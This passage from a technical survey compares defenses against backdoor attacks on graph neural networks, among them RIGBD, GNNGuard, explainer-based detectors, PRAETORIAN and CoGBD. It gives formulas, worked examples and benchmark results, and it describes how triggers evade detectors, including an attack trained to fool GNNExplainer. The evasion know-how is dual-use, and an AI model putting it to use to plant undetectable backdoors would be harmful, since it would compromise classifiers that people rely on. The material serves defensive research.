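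DPGBA's in-distribution triggers evade outlier detection because the attacker trains the generator to imitate nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs well. Zhang and Dai found that on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the triggers' reconstruction errors cluster around the average for clean nodes. So the 3% of nodes with the highest errors are almost all clean, and a cutoff low enough to catch the triggers would also remove a large part of the graph. Five other outlier detectors did no better, and the attack succeeded at least 90.9% of the time against each one on all four datasets.

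A defender who sets a 3% quota is also guessing the size of the attack. On PubMed, 40 triggers of three nodes each make up 120 of the roughly 480 nodes that the defender removes. On Cora, the same 40 triggers would be about 5% of the training graph, which exceeds the quota.

A defender could combine pruning with outlier detection. Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA and tested it against pruning, and the attack succeeded 89 to 95% of the time. The outlier detection results they report alongside these are identical to those for DPGBA without the penalty, so they don't show that one set of triggers can pass both tests.

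### Giving unlike neighbors less weight

A defender can also keep every node and reduce the influence of suspicious links. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, did this to counter attackers who add misleading links to the training graph, without any trigger. Like pruning, their method assumes that similar nodes link to each other. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarity $s_{vu}$ between the current vectors of node $v$ and its neighbor $u$, and turns it into a weight:

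$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{s_{vu}}{\sum_{j} s_{vj}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \alpha_{vv} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The sum runs over the neighbors of $v$, and $n$ is the number of neighbors with nonzero similarity. A learned function then sets some of the weights to zero. Finally, each layer blends its weights with the previous layer's so that the graph doesn't change abruptly during training.

Suppose a target has three ordinary neighbors with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, plus one trigger node. In a plain average, the trigger node would have a weight of 0.2. If the trigger node's similarity is 0.1, GNNGuard lowers this weight to $0.1/1.6 \cdot 0.8 = 0.05$. If its similarity is 0.9, GNNGuard raises the weight to $0.9/2.4 \cdot 0.8 = 0.30$, which helps the attacker.

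In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran three attacks on six datasets with and without GNNGuard. GNNGuard cut GTA's success rate to almost zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but it raised UGBA's on PubMed and Flickr and DPGBA's on Flickr. It also reduced clean accuracy, in the worst case from 74.1% to 60.8% on CiteSeer.

GNNGuard did much better against the attacks it was built for. In one test, Zhang and Zitnik attacked a GCN on Cora by adding misleading links to 40 chosen nodes. The model classified 25% of these nodes correctly without a defense and 70.5% with GNNGuard.

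### Dropping links at random to find unstable predictions

Zhang and colleagues' own defense, RIGBD (robustness inspired graph backdoor defense), is based on the assumption that removing the link between a poisoned node and its trigger changes the node's prediction sharply. Removing a link from a clean node should change its prediction little, because that prediction draws on several neighbors. The defense therefore does not depend on whether trigger nodes look unusual.

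The obvious test is to remove each neighbor of each node in turn and run the model again. This is slow, because a two-layer GNN needs the node's whole two-link neighborhood every time, and on OGB-arxiv that is roughly 190 nodes for an average node. It also fails when two links connect the trigger to its target, since removing either one leaves the other in place. RIGBD instead removes many links at once:

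1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included. Its layers combine only the neighbors' vectors and leave out the node's own.
2. Delete each link with probability $\beta$ and record the model's prediction for every labeled node. Repeat this $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time. If a node loses all its neighbors, restore them.
3. Score each node by how far its predictions move.
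4. Sort the nodes by score and take the label of the top node as the target class. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag every node above that point.
5. Train a new GNN of any design that unlearns the flagged examples.

The score in step 3 is

$$s(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(p_v, p_v^k), \qquad \text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $p_v$ contains the class probabilities on the full graph and $p_v^k$ those after the $k$-th round of deletion. Take two classes and a poisoned node whose probabilities go from $(0.96, 0.04)$ to $(0.10, 0.90)$ when its trigger disappears. That round adds 2.05 to the score. A clean node that goes from $(0.90, 0.10)$ to $(0.85, 0.15)$ adds 0.01.

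If a trigger is attached by two links, each round with $\beta = 0.5$ has a 25% chance of removing both, so the probability that at least one of 20 rounds does so is 99.7%. On OGB-arxiv, ten rounds took 0.09 seconds, compared with 42.56 seconds for removing neighbors one at a time.

The procedure can miss some backdoors. A poisoned node whose only neighbor is its trigger stays attached to it, because step 2 restores the link. Step 4 looks for a single target class, so an attacker who uses several, as in EUMC, could make the search stop early. A trigger written into the target node's own features has no link to remove. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that attach new nodes and falsify labels.

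### What the theory covers

RIGBD's theory covers a single layer, before the nonlinear function is applied. It assumes that a node's features depend only on its label, that they are independent of one another, and that none exceeds a limit $B$.

The first theorem is that random deletion leaves a clean node's expected output unchanged for any $\beta$. Every neighbor is equally likely to disappear, so the mix of neighbors stays the same on average. The layers leave out the node's own vector because its share of the average would change as neighbors disappear. In an average over a node and four neighbors, the node's own share is 1/5, but it rises to 1/3 when two neighbors disappear, which shifts the output even if all the neighbors are alike. The proof assumes every node keeps exactly a share $1-\beta$ of its links, so the result is only approximate when weights depend on degree.

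The second theorem limits how far one round can move a clean node:

$$P\left(\|h_v^k - \mathbb{E}[h_v]\|_2 \geq t\right) \leq 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d_k t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of remaining neighbors, $M$ is the number of features, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proof assumes that all nodes have the same number of links.

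The bound has the same form as the one in the BA-Logic paper and is too loose for the same reason. Even at half the largest possible distance, it falls below 1 on Cora only if a node has at least 16 neighbors left after deletion, and the average Cora node starts with 4.

By the third theorem, a trigger's link disappears in $K\beta$ rounds on average, which is 10 rounds at the default settings of $K = 20$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The chance that it never disappears is $(1-\beta)^K$, or about one in a million at the defaults. With $K = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a link has only a 19% chance of disappearing at least once, and RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. This close match suggests that nearly every poisoned node that loses its trigger becomes unstable, but the evidence for this is experimental, and no theorem proves it.

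### Why deleting the flagged nodes is not enough

If a defender stopped after step 4, deleted the flagged nodes and trained an ordinary GNN, any poisoned nodes that escaped detection would still plant the backdoor. When RIGBD found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, deleting them left DPGBA with an attack success rate of about 80%.

Even perfect detection would not fully stop the attack, because in-distribution triggers can resemble the neighbors of genuine target-class nodes. Zhang and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from the training graph and trained a clean GCN. The triggers still succeeded 34.7% of the time on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.3% and 2.5% for a random guess among the classes.

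RIGBD therefore keeps the flagged nodes $V_s$ and trains against their labels:

$$\min_f \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f(v)_{y_t} + \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell(f(v), y_v)$$

The right-hand sum is the usual loss on the other labeled nodes $V_L$. The left-hand sum falls as the model becomes less confident that a flagged node belongs to the target class $y_t$. A flagged node with a probability of 0.9 for that class contributes −0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. This term has no lower limit, so reducing the probability further always lowers it. The genuine target-class nodes in the right-hand sum keep the model from ceasing to predict the class altogether.

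The model thus learns to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. Undetected triggers usually have a weaker effect and look similar to the detected ones, so the model learns to treat them the same way. With the same 17.4% of poisoned nodes flagged, unlearning cut DPGBA's success rate to 1.86%.

In principle, an attacker could exploit the new rule by attaching triggers to genuine members of the target class so that the model assigns them to another class. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

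The RIGBD paper tests the method's parts separately on triggers attached by two links. Deleting the nodes flagged by random dropping gave an attack success rate almost 40% lower than deleting those flagged by removing neighbors one at a time. Adding unlearning brought the rate close to zero. For triggers attached by one link, removing neighbors one at a time worked as well as random dropping or slightly better, so random dropping's advantage there is mainly speed.

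### RIGBD's own results

The next table compares the attack success rates (%) that Zhang and colleagues report for a GCN under the four defenses. Each trigger has three nodes, and the attacker poisons 40 nodes in Cora and 565 in OGB-arxiv.

| Defense | GTA, Cora | UGBA, Cora | DPGBA, Cora | GTA, OGB-arxiv | UGBA, OGB-arxiv | DPGBA, OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.7 | 75.3 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
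| Similarity pruning | 17.6 | 98.9 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Outlier detection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.3 |
| GNNGuard | 40.2 | 43.2 | 85.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| RIGBD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of these rows probably reuse earlier measurements. The pruning figures for GTA and UGBA match, to two decimals, those Dai and colleagues reported in 2023, although the 2023 tests averaged results over three architectures and poisoned only 10 nodes on Cora and 160 on OGB-arxiv. The two papers share three authors.

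Across all six datasets and three attacks, RIGBD kept the attack success rate at or below 0.34%. Its clean accuracy was often slightly higher than the undefended model's and never more than 1.1 points lower. On unattacked graphs, where the two-in-a-row rule rarely flags many nodes, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. RIGBD also worked with GAT and GraphSAGE models, with one-node triggers, and with 10 to 160 poisoned nodes on Cora.

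The detection figures vary more. Recall is the share of poisoned nodes that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged nodes that are poisoned. Each cell gives recall, then precision, in percent.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 91.2 / 94.0 | 82.0 / 90.5 | 69.5 / 98.1 | 84.9 / 90.3 |
| UGBA | 96.8 / 100 | 88.7 / 96.6 | 98.6 / 97.2 | 95.6 / 96.3 |
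| DPGBA | 100 / 100 | 85.0 / 91.0 | 97.9 / 100 | 90.5 / 93.9 |

On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD flagged about 511 of the 565 nodes poisoned by DPGBA, along with some 33 clean ones. Zhang and colleagues write that recall always exceeds 80%, but it did not for GTA on Flickr. The attack's success rate there was still zero, which supports their view that unlearning makes up for missed nodes.

They ran all of these tests themselves in 2024, before attacks such as SPEAR and BA-Logic appeared.

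### Graphs whose neighbors are unlike

On some graphs, linked nodes usually have different labels or features, a pattern called heterophily. Low similarity is normal there, so similarity pruning and GNNGuard can't use it to identify suspicious edges.

Zhang and Zitnik adapted GNNGuard to compare the patterns of links around two nodes instead of their features. They tested it on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in which a node's label depends only on its position in the structure. The attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5% without a defense and to 71.5% with the adapted version. To choose this version, a defender would have to know beforehand that structure determines the labels.

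RIGBD does not use similarity, but dissimilar neighbors can still make its test harder, because losing one may change a clean node's prediction more than losing a similar one. Zhang and colleagues measured this with UGBA, ten rounds and $\beta = 0.5$. On Cora, poisoned nodes had an average score of 12.7, and clean nodes with one to three links scored between 0.5 and 0.7. On Texas, a heterophilic network of web pages, poisoned nodes scored 4.1 and clean ones between 0.7 and 1.5.

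The gap was still wide enough for detection on Texas and two similar networks. The table shows results for DPGBA with 20 poisoned nodes, as percentages.

| | Wisconsin | Cornell | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, no defense | 100 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Success rate, RIGBD | 0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Clean accuracy, no defense | 48 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Clean accuracy, RIGBD | 48 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Recall | 90 | 70 | 80 |
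| Precision | 95 | 100 | 70 |

Clean accuracy stayed the same on Wisconsin, rose on Cornell and fell by 1.5 points on Texas. Each network has fewer than 300 nodes, which leaves about 20 clean test nodes per run, so differences of this size mean little. The undefended GCN was also wrong on at least half of the clean nodes, so a defense had little accuracy to reduce.

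## Can explanation methods reveal the trigger?

A defender can also look for triggers with an explainer, which scores how much each node, link or feature contributed to one prediction. When a trigger is present, the explanation should point to it, and the defender can delete it. This assumes that the trigger decides the prediction, that the explainer finds whatever decided it, and that ordinary predictions rarely depend on as few links as a trigger contains.

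### How GNNExplainer works

The best-known explainer for GNNs comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. It starts from a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and learns a mask, which is a weight between 0 and 1 for every link that could affect that prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the mask $M$ to minimize

$$-\log P\left(\hat{y} \mid A \odot s(M),\, X\right) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} s(M_{jk})$$

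$\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $A$ has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere, $X$ holds the features, and $s$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The left term is low when the masked graph still gives the same prediction, and the right term grows with every link the mask keeps. Another term pushes the mask weights toward 0 or 1, and a separate mask selects features. The explainer then drops the links with low weights and returns the rest.

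Suppose a node has five links, $\lambda = 0.1$, and the model gives the target class a probability of 0.98 with all five links and 0.95 with the trigger's link alone. The loss is $0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52$ for all five links and $0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15$ for the trigger's link, so the explanation shrinks to that link. On a clean node, where each neighbor contributes a little, one link might give a probability of only 0.5. The loss for that link alone would be 0.79, so keeping all five is better.

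Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted motifs that determined the labels, which is close to a defender's problem. It identified the planted links 17.1% more accurately on average than the two alternatives they tried. But they set the size of the explanation to the true size of the motif, and a defender doesn't know the size of the trigger. They also acknowledge that their derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the search may not find the best explanation.

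### Finding poisoned graphs

The earliest detector of this kind comes from Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*. It checks graphs as they arrive for classification. An explainer marks the most important links, and the defender measures two drops in the predicted label's probability, one after deleting those links (fidelity) and one after keeping only them (infidelity). The score is fidelity minus infidelity. The original probability cancels out, which leaves

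$$ES = p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{deleted}}$$

where $p_{\text{kept}}$ is the probability with only the important links and $p_{\text{deleted}}$ the probability without them. A triggered graph might score $0.93 - 0.10 = 0.83$, and a clean graph with many contributing links $0.60 - 0.70 = -0.10$.

The defender needs a small set of clean graphs and uses their highest score as the cutoff. With 50 clean graphs from the same source, a new clean graph has about a 2% chance of exceeding the cutoff. The defender then deletes the important links from any graph above it. On the MUTAG molecule dataset, this defense lowered the attack success rate from 0.77 to 0.05. Accuracy on clean molecules from the AIDS dataset fell by 0.04 in one setting. Most of the missed triggers were in sparse graphs, where every link matters to the prediction.

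In *XGBD*, Guan, Du and Liu (2023) got much worse results when they tested this score on training graphs. Its AUC, here the chance that a poisoned graph scores higher than a clean one, was between 0.54 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. They computed the score with GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li used integrated gradients, so the choice of explainer may account for some of the gap.

XGBD needs no clean graphs. The defender trains a GNN on the poisoned data and uses an explainer to extract a subgraph of at most four or six nodes from each training graph. The defender then adds the subgraph's immediate neighbors and feeds the resulting fragment to the model. If the loss on this fragment is below 0.00001, meaning that the model predicts the training label with near certainty, the defender treats the graph as poisoned.

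XGBD's detection accuracy was 92 to 98% across three datasets and three attacks, but only 10% of the graphs were poisoned, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%. The AUC is more informative, and ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on MUTAG and on ENZYMES, a set of proteins. On AIDS it ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, and ranking graphs by training loss alone did as well or better. In a test of XGBD's parts, training loss alone gave an AUC of 0.81, adding the explainer raised it to 0.92, and the remaining steps added only 0.02.

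### Seven signs instead of one

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* that explanations do not reliably reveal the trigger. On one MUTAG graph, GNNExplainer's link mask kept all six of the trigger's links. On a PROTEINS graph, its explanation included both trigger and clean parts, and on a DBLP graph it missed most of the trigger's links. Two other explainers were similarly inconsistent.

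They therefore combined seven signs, most of them by-products of running GNNExplainer:

- the model's confidence on the explanatory subgraph;
- a version of Jiang and Li's score;
- how densely the nodes in the subgraph are linked;
- how much the number of links varies between nodes, measured in the subgraph and in the whole graph;
- how early the explainer's loss drops, and how sharply.

The defender measures these signs on 50 clean graphs and sets each cutoff at the upper or lower quartile. Downer and colleagues suggest flagging a training graph when at least two signs pass their cutoffs. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over datasets. The last column is a calculated baseline for a detector that flags every graph.

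| Attack | Two of seven signs | Jiang and Li's score | XGBD | Flagging every graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Random subgraphs, correct labels | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Random subgraphs on unimportant nodes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Motifs | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Link changes chosen by gradients | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Links chosen to evade GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

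The baseline depends on how many of the tested graphs were poisoned. Downer and colleagues state a rate of 20%, but their accuracy figures imply a much higher one. A detector that requires all seven signs should flag almost nothing, so its accuracy should roughly equal the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 13% for the attack with correct labels and 42 to 55% for the others. If these figures do approximate the share of clean graphs, the combined signs beat the baseline by 0.07 to 0.15 on four attacks and fall below it on the other two. When the researchers loosened the cutoffs to the median, the F1 score for the attack with correct labels rose to 0.933, almost exactly the baseline.

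### Deleting the decisive link from a node

In node classification, a trigger usually reaches its target through one link, so the defender can delete that link just before the model predicts. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, do this without clean data. They score links with integrated gradients, which raise all inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and add up the gradients along the way:

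$$I_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $x_i$ is 1 for every existing link. The defender deletes the highest-scoring link if its score exceeds

$$\beta = 0.45 + \frac{0.35}{1 + e^{1.2(d - 3.5)}}$$

where $d$ is the target's number of links. The cutoff is 0.78 for a node with one link and 0.45 for a node with ten, because losing a link harms a node with few neighbors more. The defender then recomputes the scores and repeats, deleting up to about a quarter of the node's links.

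The table shows results for UGBA, whose triggers resemble their targets, as percentages averaged over a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model. The last two columns are for clean models.

| Dataset | Success, no defense | Success, similarity pruning | Success, E-SAGE | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, E-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.1 | 75.8 | 6.1 | 82.9 | 77.7 |
| PubMed | 93.2 | 92.9 | 6.4 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
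| Flickr | 97.6 | 97.7 | 0.1 | 41.8 | 41.8 |

The success rates include test nodes that already belong to the target class, so some of the remaining 6% is probably correct classification. E-SAGE lowers accuracy on Cora by over 5 points, compared with 2.6 for similarity pruning. E-SAGE does not depend on how ordinary a trigger's features look, which should help against in-distribution triggers, but its tests did not include DPGBA.

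### Searching for changes that flip the label

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DMGNN*, do test DPGBA. They use counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to a graph that make the model predict a different label. To find them, the defender scrambles the links of a graph step by step and trains a network to rebuild it. One loss rewards rebuilt graphs $\tilde{G}$ that lose the original label:

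$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log\left(1 - f(\tilde{G})_{\hat{y}}\right)$$

The loss falls as the rebuilt graph becomes less likely to keep its original label, from 2.30 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.05 at a probability of 0.05. Another loss keeps the rebuilt graph close to the original, so that the changes look like ordinary data. The defender does not know the target class, and identifies it by checking whether the changes found for one class consistently flip nodes of other classes to that class.

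Many changes can flip the same label, and most of them are not the trigger. The defender therefore starts from random links and repeatedly denoises them, steering toward subgraphs that the model assigns to the target class with 90% confidence. The defender then deletes whichever of these subgraphs, when removed, makes the model most confident in another class.

The next table compares how well DMGNN and RIGBD, the defense based on randomly dropping links, defend against DPGBA. The figures are percentages from tests by Sui and colleagues.

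| Dataset | Success, no defense | Success, RIGBD | Success, DMGNN | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, RIGBD | Accuracy, DMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.6 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| PubMed | 89.9 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Flickr | 92.2 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 94.9 | 11.4 | 1.3 | 67.7 | 60.3 | 64.9 |

RIGBD did far worse in these tests than in the paper that introduced it, where it cut the attack success rate to almost zero with little loss of accuracy. Sui and colleagues put different numbers of poisoned nodes in different classes, and argue that RIGBD loses accuracy when one class contains many poisoned nodes because it never restores their correct labels. Each team found its own defense better, so the comparison needs an independent test.

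Attack success rates under DMGNN are also surprisingly low for a defense that only removes triggers. Once a trigger is gone, the model should still put some nodes into the target class by mistake. The Flickr model is wrong on more than half of its clean nodes, so a rate of 2.5% is plausible only if the model rarely predicts the target class.

Both stages of the DMGNN defense matter. Without the counterfactual loss, the DPGBA attack still succeeded 71.8% of the time on OGB-arxiv. Without the final subgraph selection, accuracy on PubMed fell by more than 20 points, probably because the defense deleted many genuine links.

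### When the trigger does not stand out

In a clean-label attack, the trigger does not have to determine the model's prediction for the training node that carries it. In the BA-Logic paper, Zhang and colleagues found that trigger nodes from earlier attacks were seldom among the three nodes most important to a prediction, and counting the top five raised their share by at most 3 percentage points. A defender searching the training data with an explainer would miss many of these triggers. The weakest of these attacks mostly failed, but UGBA still succeeded on most Cora targets.

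At test time, the trigger has to overcome evidence for another class, so it should be easier to find than in the training data. Against clean-label attacks, checking inputs as they arrive, as Jiang and Li do and as Yuan and colleagues do, therefore has an advantage over filtering the training data. BA-Logic trains its triggers to dominate the prediction, which should make them more visible to an explainer, though BA-Logic's gradient-based measure of importance differs from GNNExplainer's mask.

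When a node has several triggers, a few strong links can make the others look unimportant. Yuan and colleagues found this with TDGIA, a test-time attack that attaches several subgraphs, so E-SAGE recomputes the scores after each deletion. E-SAGE also lowered UGBA's success rate when the attacker attached two or three triggers. Equally strong triggers could be harder to detect because integrated gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output. If three triggers shared a change of 0.9 equally, each would score 0.3, and E-SAGE would miss all three because its cutoff never drops below 0.45. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the software rescales the scores.

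Some clean predictions also depend on a small part of the graph. When Ying and colleagues explained predictions of whether molecules cause mutations, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. A clean molecule with such a group can produce the same signature as a trigger, and a defender who deletes the group removes the evidence for the correct label. XGBD's AUC of 0.88 to 0.94 on MUTAG, a small set of similar molecules, suggests that these groups did not prevent detection there.

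### Attacks trained against the explainer

Attackers can use explainers too. For instance, *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023) uses GNNExplainer to study where to place triggers.

Downer and colleagues trained an attack to evade GNNExplainer. A generator scores every missing link in a graph, and the attacker adds the link with the highest score. The attacker then runs a simplified version of GNNExplainer on a surrogate model and trains the generator to lower the weight that the explainer's mask gives the added link. After each round, the attacker poisons the data with the new triggers and retrains the surrogate.

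The combined signs detected this attack with an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for random subgraphs. The attack's success rate was between 61 and 67%, about the same as for random subgraphs, so evading the explainer did little to weaken it. But this was a mild test, because the generator minimizes only the mask weights, while the detector also uses the model's confidence, the shape of the explainer's loss curve and the variation in node degree. An attacker who knew the whole detector could train against all of these signs.

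### Running time

An explainer such as GNNExplainer solves a separate optimization problem for every prediction. Guan and colleagues timed XGBD on datasets of molecules and proteins whose graphs average 16 to 33 nodes. It took about 6 seconds per graph with GNNExplainer and 23 to 88 seconds with SubgraphX, its default explainer. Checking the 2,000 graphs in the AIDS dataset would take about 13 hours with SubgraphX, but 21 minutes with PGExplainer, which trains one network to explain many predictions. Detection with PGExplainer was nearly as good.

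In node classification, the explainer has to cover the target's whole neighborhood, which grows quickly with each layer of the GNN. When a neighborhood had more than 300 links, Yuan and colleagues randomly kept five neighbors of each neighbor. This cut the running time from 4.62 to 2.43 seconds on OGB-arxiv and from 1.24 to 0.73 seconds on Flickr. These are probably times per node, in which case checking every node in OGB-arxiv would take almost five days. RIGBD's random link deletion takes only a fraction of a second on that graph. E-SAGE is therefore more practical for a few high-stakes decisions, such as approving a large payment, than for every account a platform classifies.

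## Which defenses hold against attacks they were not designed for?

Most of the defenses described so far did well in their designers' own tests. Two papers from May 2026 re-tested several of them, and in both papers every older defense failed badly against at least one attack. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, by Yang and colleagues, proposes a new defense called PRAETORIAN, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, by Pan and colleagues, proposes one called CoGBD. Each new defense kept the attack success rate below 8% in its own paper's main tests. Neither team tested the other's defense, and their measurements of the same older defenses sometimes differ by more than 90 percentage points.

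### How PRAETORIAN finds trigger nodes

PRAETORIAN has one score for groups of trigger nodes that act together and another for single nodes with a strong effect.

The internal-correlation score is high for nodes that are easy to predict from their neighbors, as the nodes of one trigger often are. The defender trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph to rebuild the features of hidden nodes from the nodes around them. The defender then hides each node $i$ in turn and compares its real features $x_i$ with the rebuilt ones $x_i'$:

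$$S_{int}(i) = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\right)^3}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and one of 0.9 gives 1,000.

For the external-influence score, the defender trains an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph, masks the features of node $i$ and measures how far the predictions for its neighbors move:

$$S_{ext}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \left(\text{KL}(p_j, \bar{p}_j) + \text{JS}(p_j, \bar{p}_j)\right)$$

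Here $p_j$ and $\bar{p}_j$ are neighbor $j$'s class probabilities before and after the masking. RIGBD uses KL, and JS is a symmetric, bounded version of it. If a trigger node's only neighbor is its target, and the target's probabilities go from $(0.96, 0.04)$ to $(0.10, 0.90)$, the trigger node scores $2.05 + 0.44 = 2.49$. An ordinary node whose neighbors' probabilities each go from $(0.90, 0.10)$ to $(0.85, 0.15)$ scores 0.01.

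The defender takes a weighted sum of the two scores. Each score's weight is the number of poisoned nodes found using that score alone, multiplied by the number of trigger nodes, so a score that wrongly flags many nodes would also get a large weight. On PubMed, this weighting cut DPGBA's success rate to 2.2%, compared with 9.6% for equal weights, but equal weights did slightly better against UGBA.

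The rest of the procedure turns scores into a new model:

1. Spread each node's score along the links, so that labeled nodes pick up the scores of any trigger nodes attached to them.
2. Sort the labeled nodes by score and cut the list at the largest gap within the top 10%. If the scores do not form two separate groups, stop and train normally.
3. Treat any label that at least five nodes above the cut share as a target class.
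4. Search the neighborhoods of the flagged nodes for trigger nodes with high scores.
5. Train a new GNN on the remaining nodes, and make it unlearn the target class for the flagged poisoned nodes and trigger nodes.

RIGBD unlearns only the poisoned nodes. When Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged nodes without unlearning, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average.

### Averages over 16 settings

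Yang and colleagues tested four attacks (random subgraphs, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The table gives averages, in percent, over the 16 combinations of attack and dataset. A GCN trained on unpoisoned graphs averaged 69.5% accuracy.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 67.9 |
| Similarity pruning | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| RIGBD | 55.4 | 66.4 |
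| Outlier detection | 53.2 | 65.4 |
| GNNGuard | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.55 | 68.8 |

PRAETORIAN's worst result was a 3.7% attack success rate, for UGBA on PubMed. GNNGuard's average combines very different results. The defense held every attack to a success rate of 32% or less on Cora and PubMed, but UGBA and DPGBA still succeeded 88 to 98% of the time on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

The comparison puts pruning and outlier detection at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues applied them only to the training graph. A defender could also screen new nodes at test time. The DPGBA paper tested outlier detection this way, and it cut GTA's success rate on Cora to zero. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GTA kept a rate of 98.5%. Their paper averages five runs but doesn't report the spread between them.

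PRAETORIAN is also slow. It took about 27 minutes on OGB-arxiv, almost all of it calculating scores, while RIGBD's random link deletion took a fraction of a second on the same graph.

The next table shows attack success rates (%) when the defender uses only one of the scores.

| Attack and dataset | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
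| UGBA, PubMed | 54.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.2 | 99.1 | 0.1 |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 3.7 | 88.1 | 2.2 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 92.7 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues explain that internal correlation misses triggers that act through a single node, as in GTA and UGBA. They say external influence misses dense triggers such as DPGBA's, which keep working when the defender masks one node. This explanation does not fit the results for UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where internal correlation found the triggers and external influence missed them.

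### Can an attacker avoid both scores?

Yang and colleagues argue that an effective attack must show up in at least one score. Their theorem splits the trigger's total effect on the target's output into the sum of the effects each trigger node would have alone, $EI$, and the remainder, $IC$. If the total has size at least $\Theta$, then $EI$ or $IC$ has size at least $\Theta/2$. This is true of any vector split into two parts, so we learn nothing specific about backdoors from it.

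The theorem also concerns quantities that PRAETORIAN does not measure. For example, the GNN described earlier averages a node's features with those of its neighbors. If a target and its 3 neighbors each contribute −1, adding five trigger nodes that each contribute 1 raises the average from −1 to 0.11, a total effect of 1.11. One trigger node alone would raise it by 0.4, so $EI$ is $5 \times 0.4 = 2.0$ and $IC$ is $1.11 - 2.0 = -0.89$. Both exceed half the total effect in absolute value, and the theorem requires this of at least one.

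The external-influence score, however, masks only one of the five trigger nodes, so the average falls only from 0.11 to 0, a tenth of the total effect. The large $IC$ in this example comes from the trigger nodes diluting one another in the average, not from how easy they are to predict from their neighbors. An attacker could therefore satisfy the theorem and still score low on both measures, so the case for PRAETORIAN depends on its experiments.

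### How CoGBD finds poisoned nodes

RIGBD and PRAETORIAN both look for trigger nodes or the links that attach them, and SPEAR, the 2025 attack that writes its trigger into a node's own features, adds neither. CoGBD instead looks for nodes whose features disagree with their neighborhood. A GCN computes a vector for each node, one small network uses it to rebuild the node's features $x_i$, and another uses it to rebuild the combined features of the neighbors, $m_i$. The node's error is

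$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \alpha \|m_i - \hat{m}_i\|^2 + \beta \|x_i - \hat{m}_i\|^2$$

where hats mark the rebuilt values. The last term compares the node's own features with its rebuilt neighborhood. The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. If a flagged node has no label, the defender treats it as a trigger node and cuts its links. If it has a label, the new model unlearns that label, with more force for larger errors.

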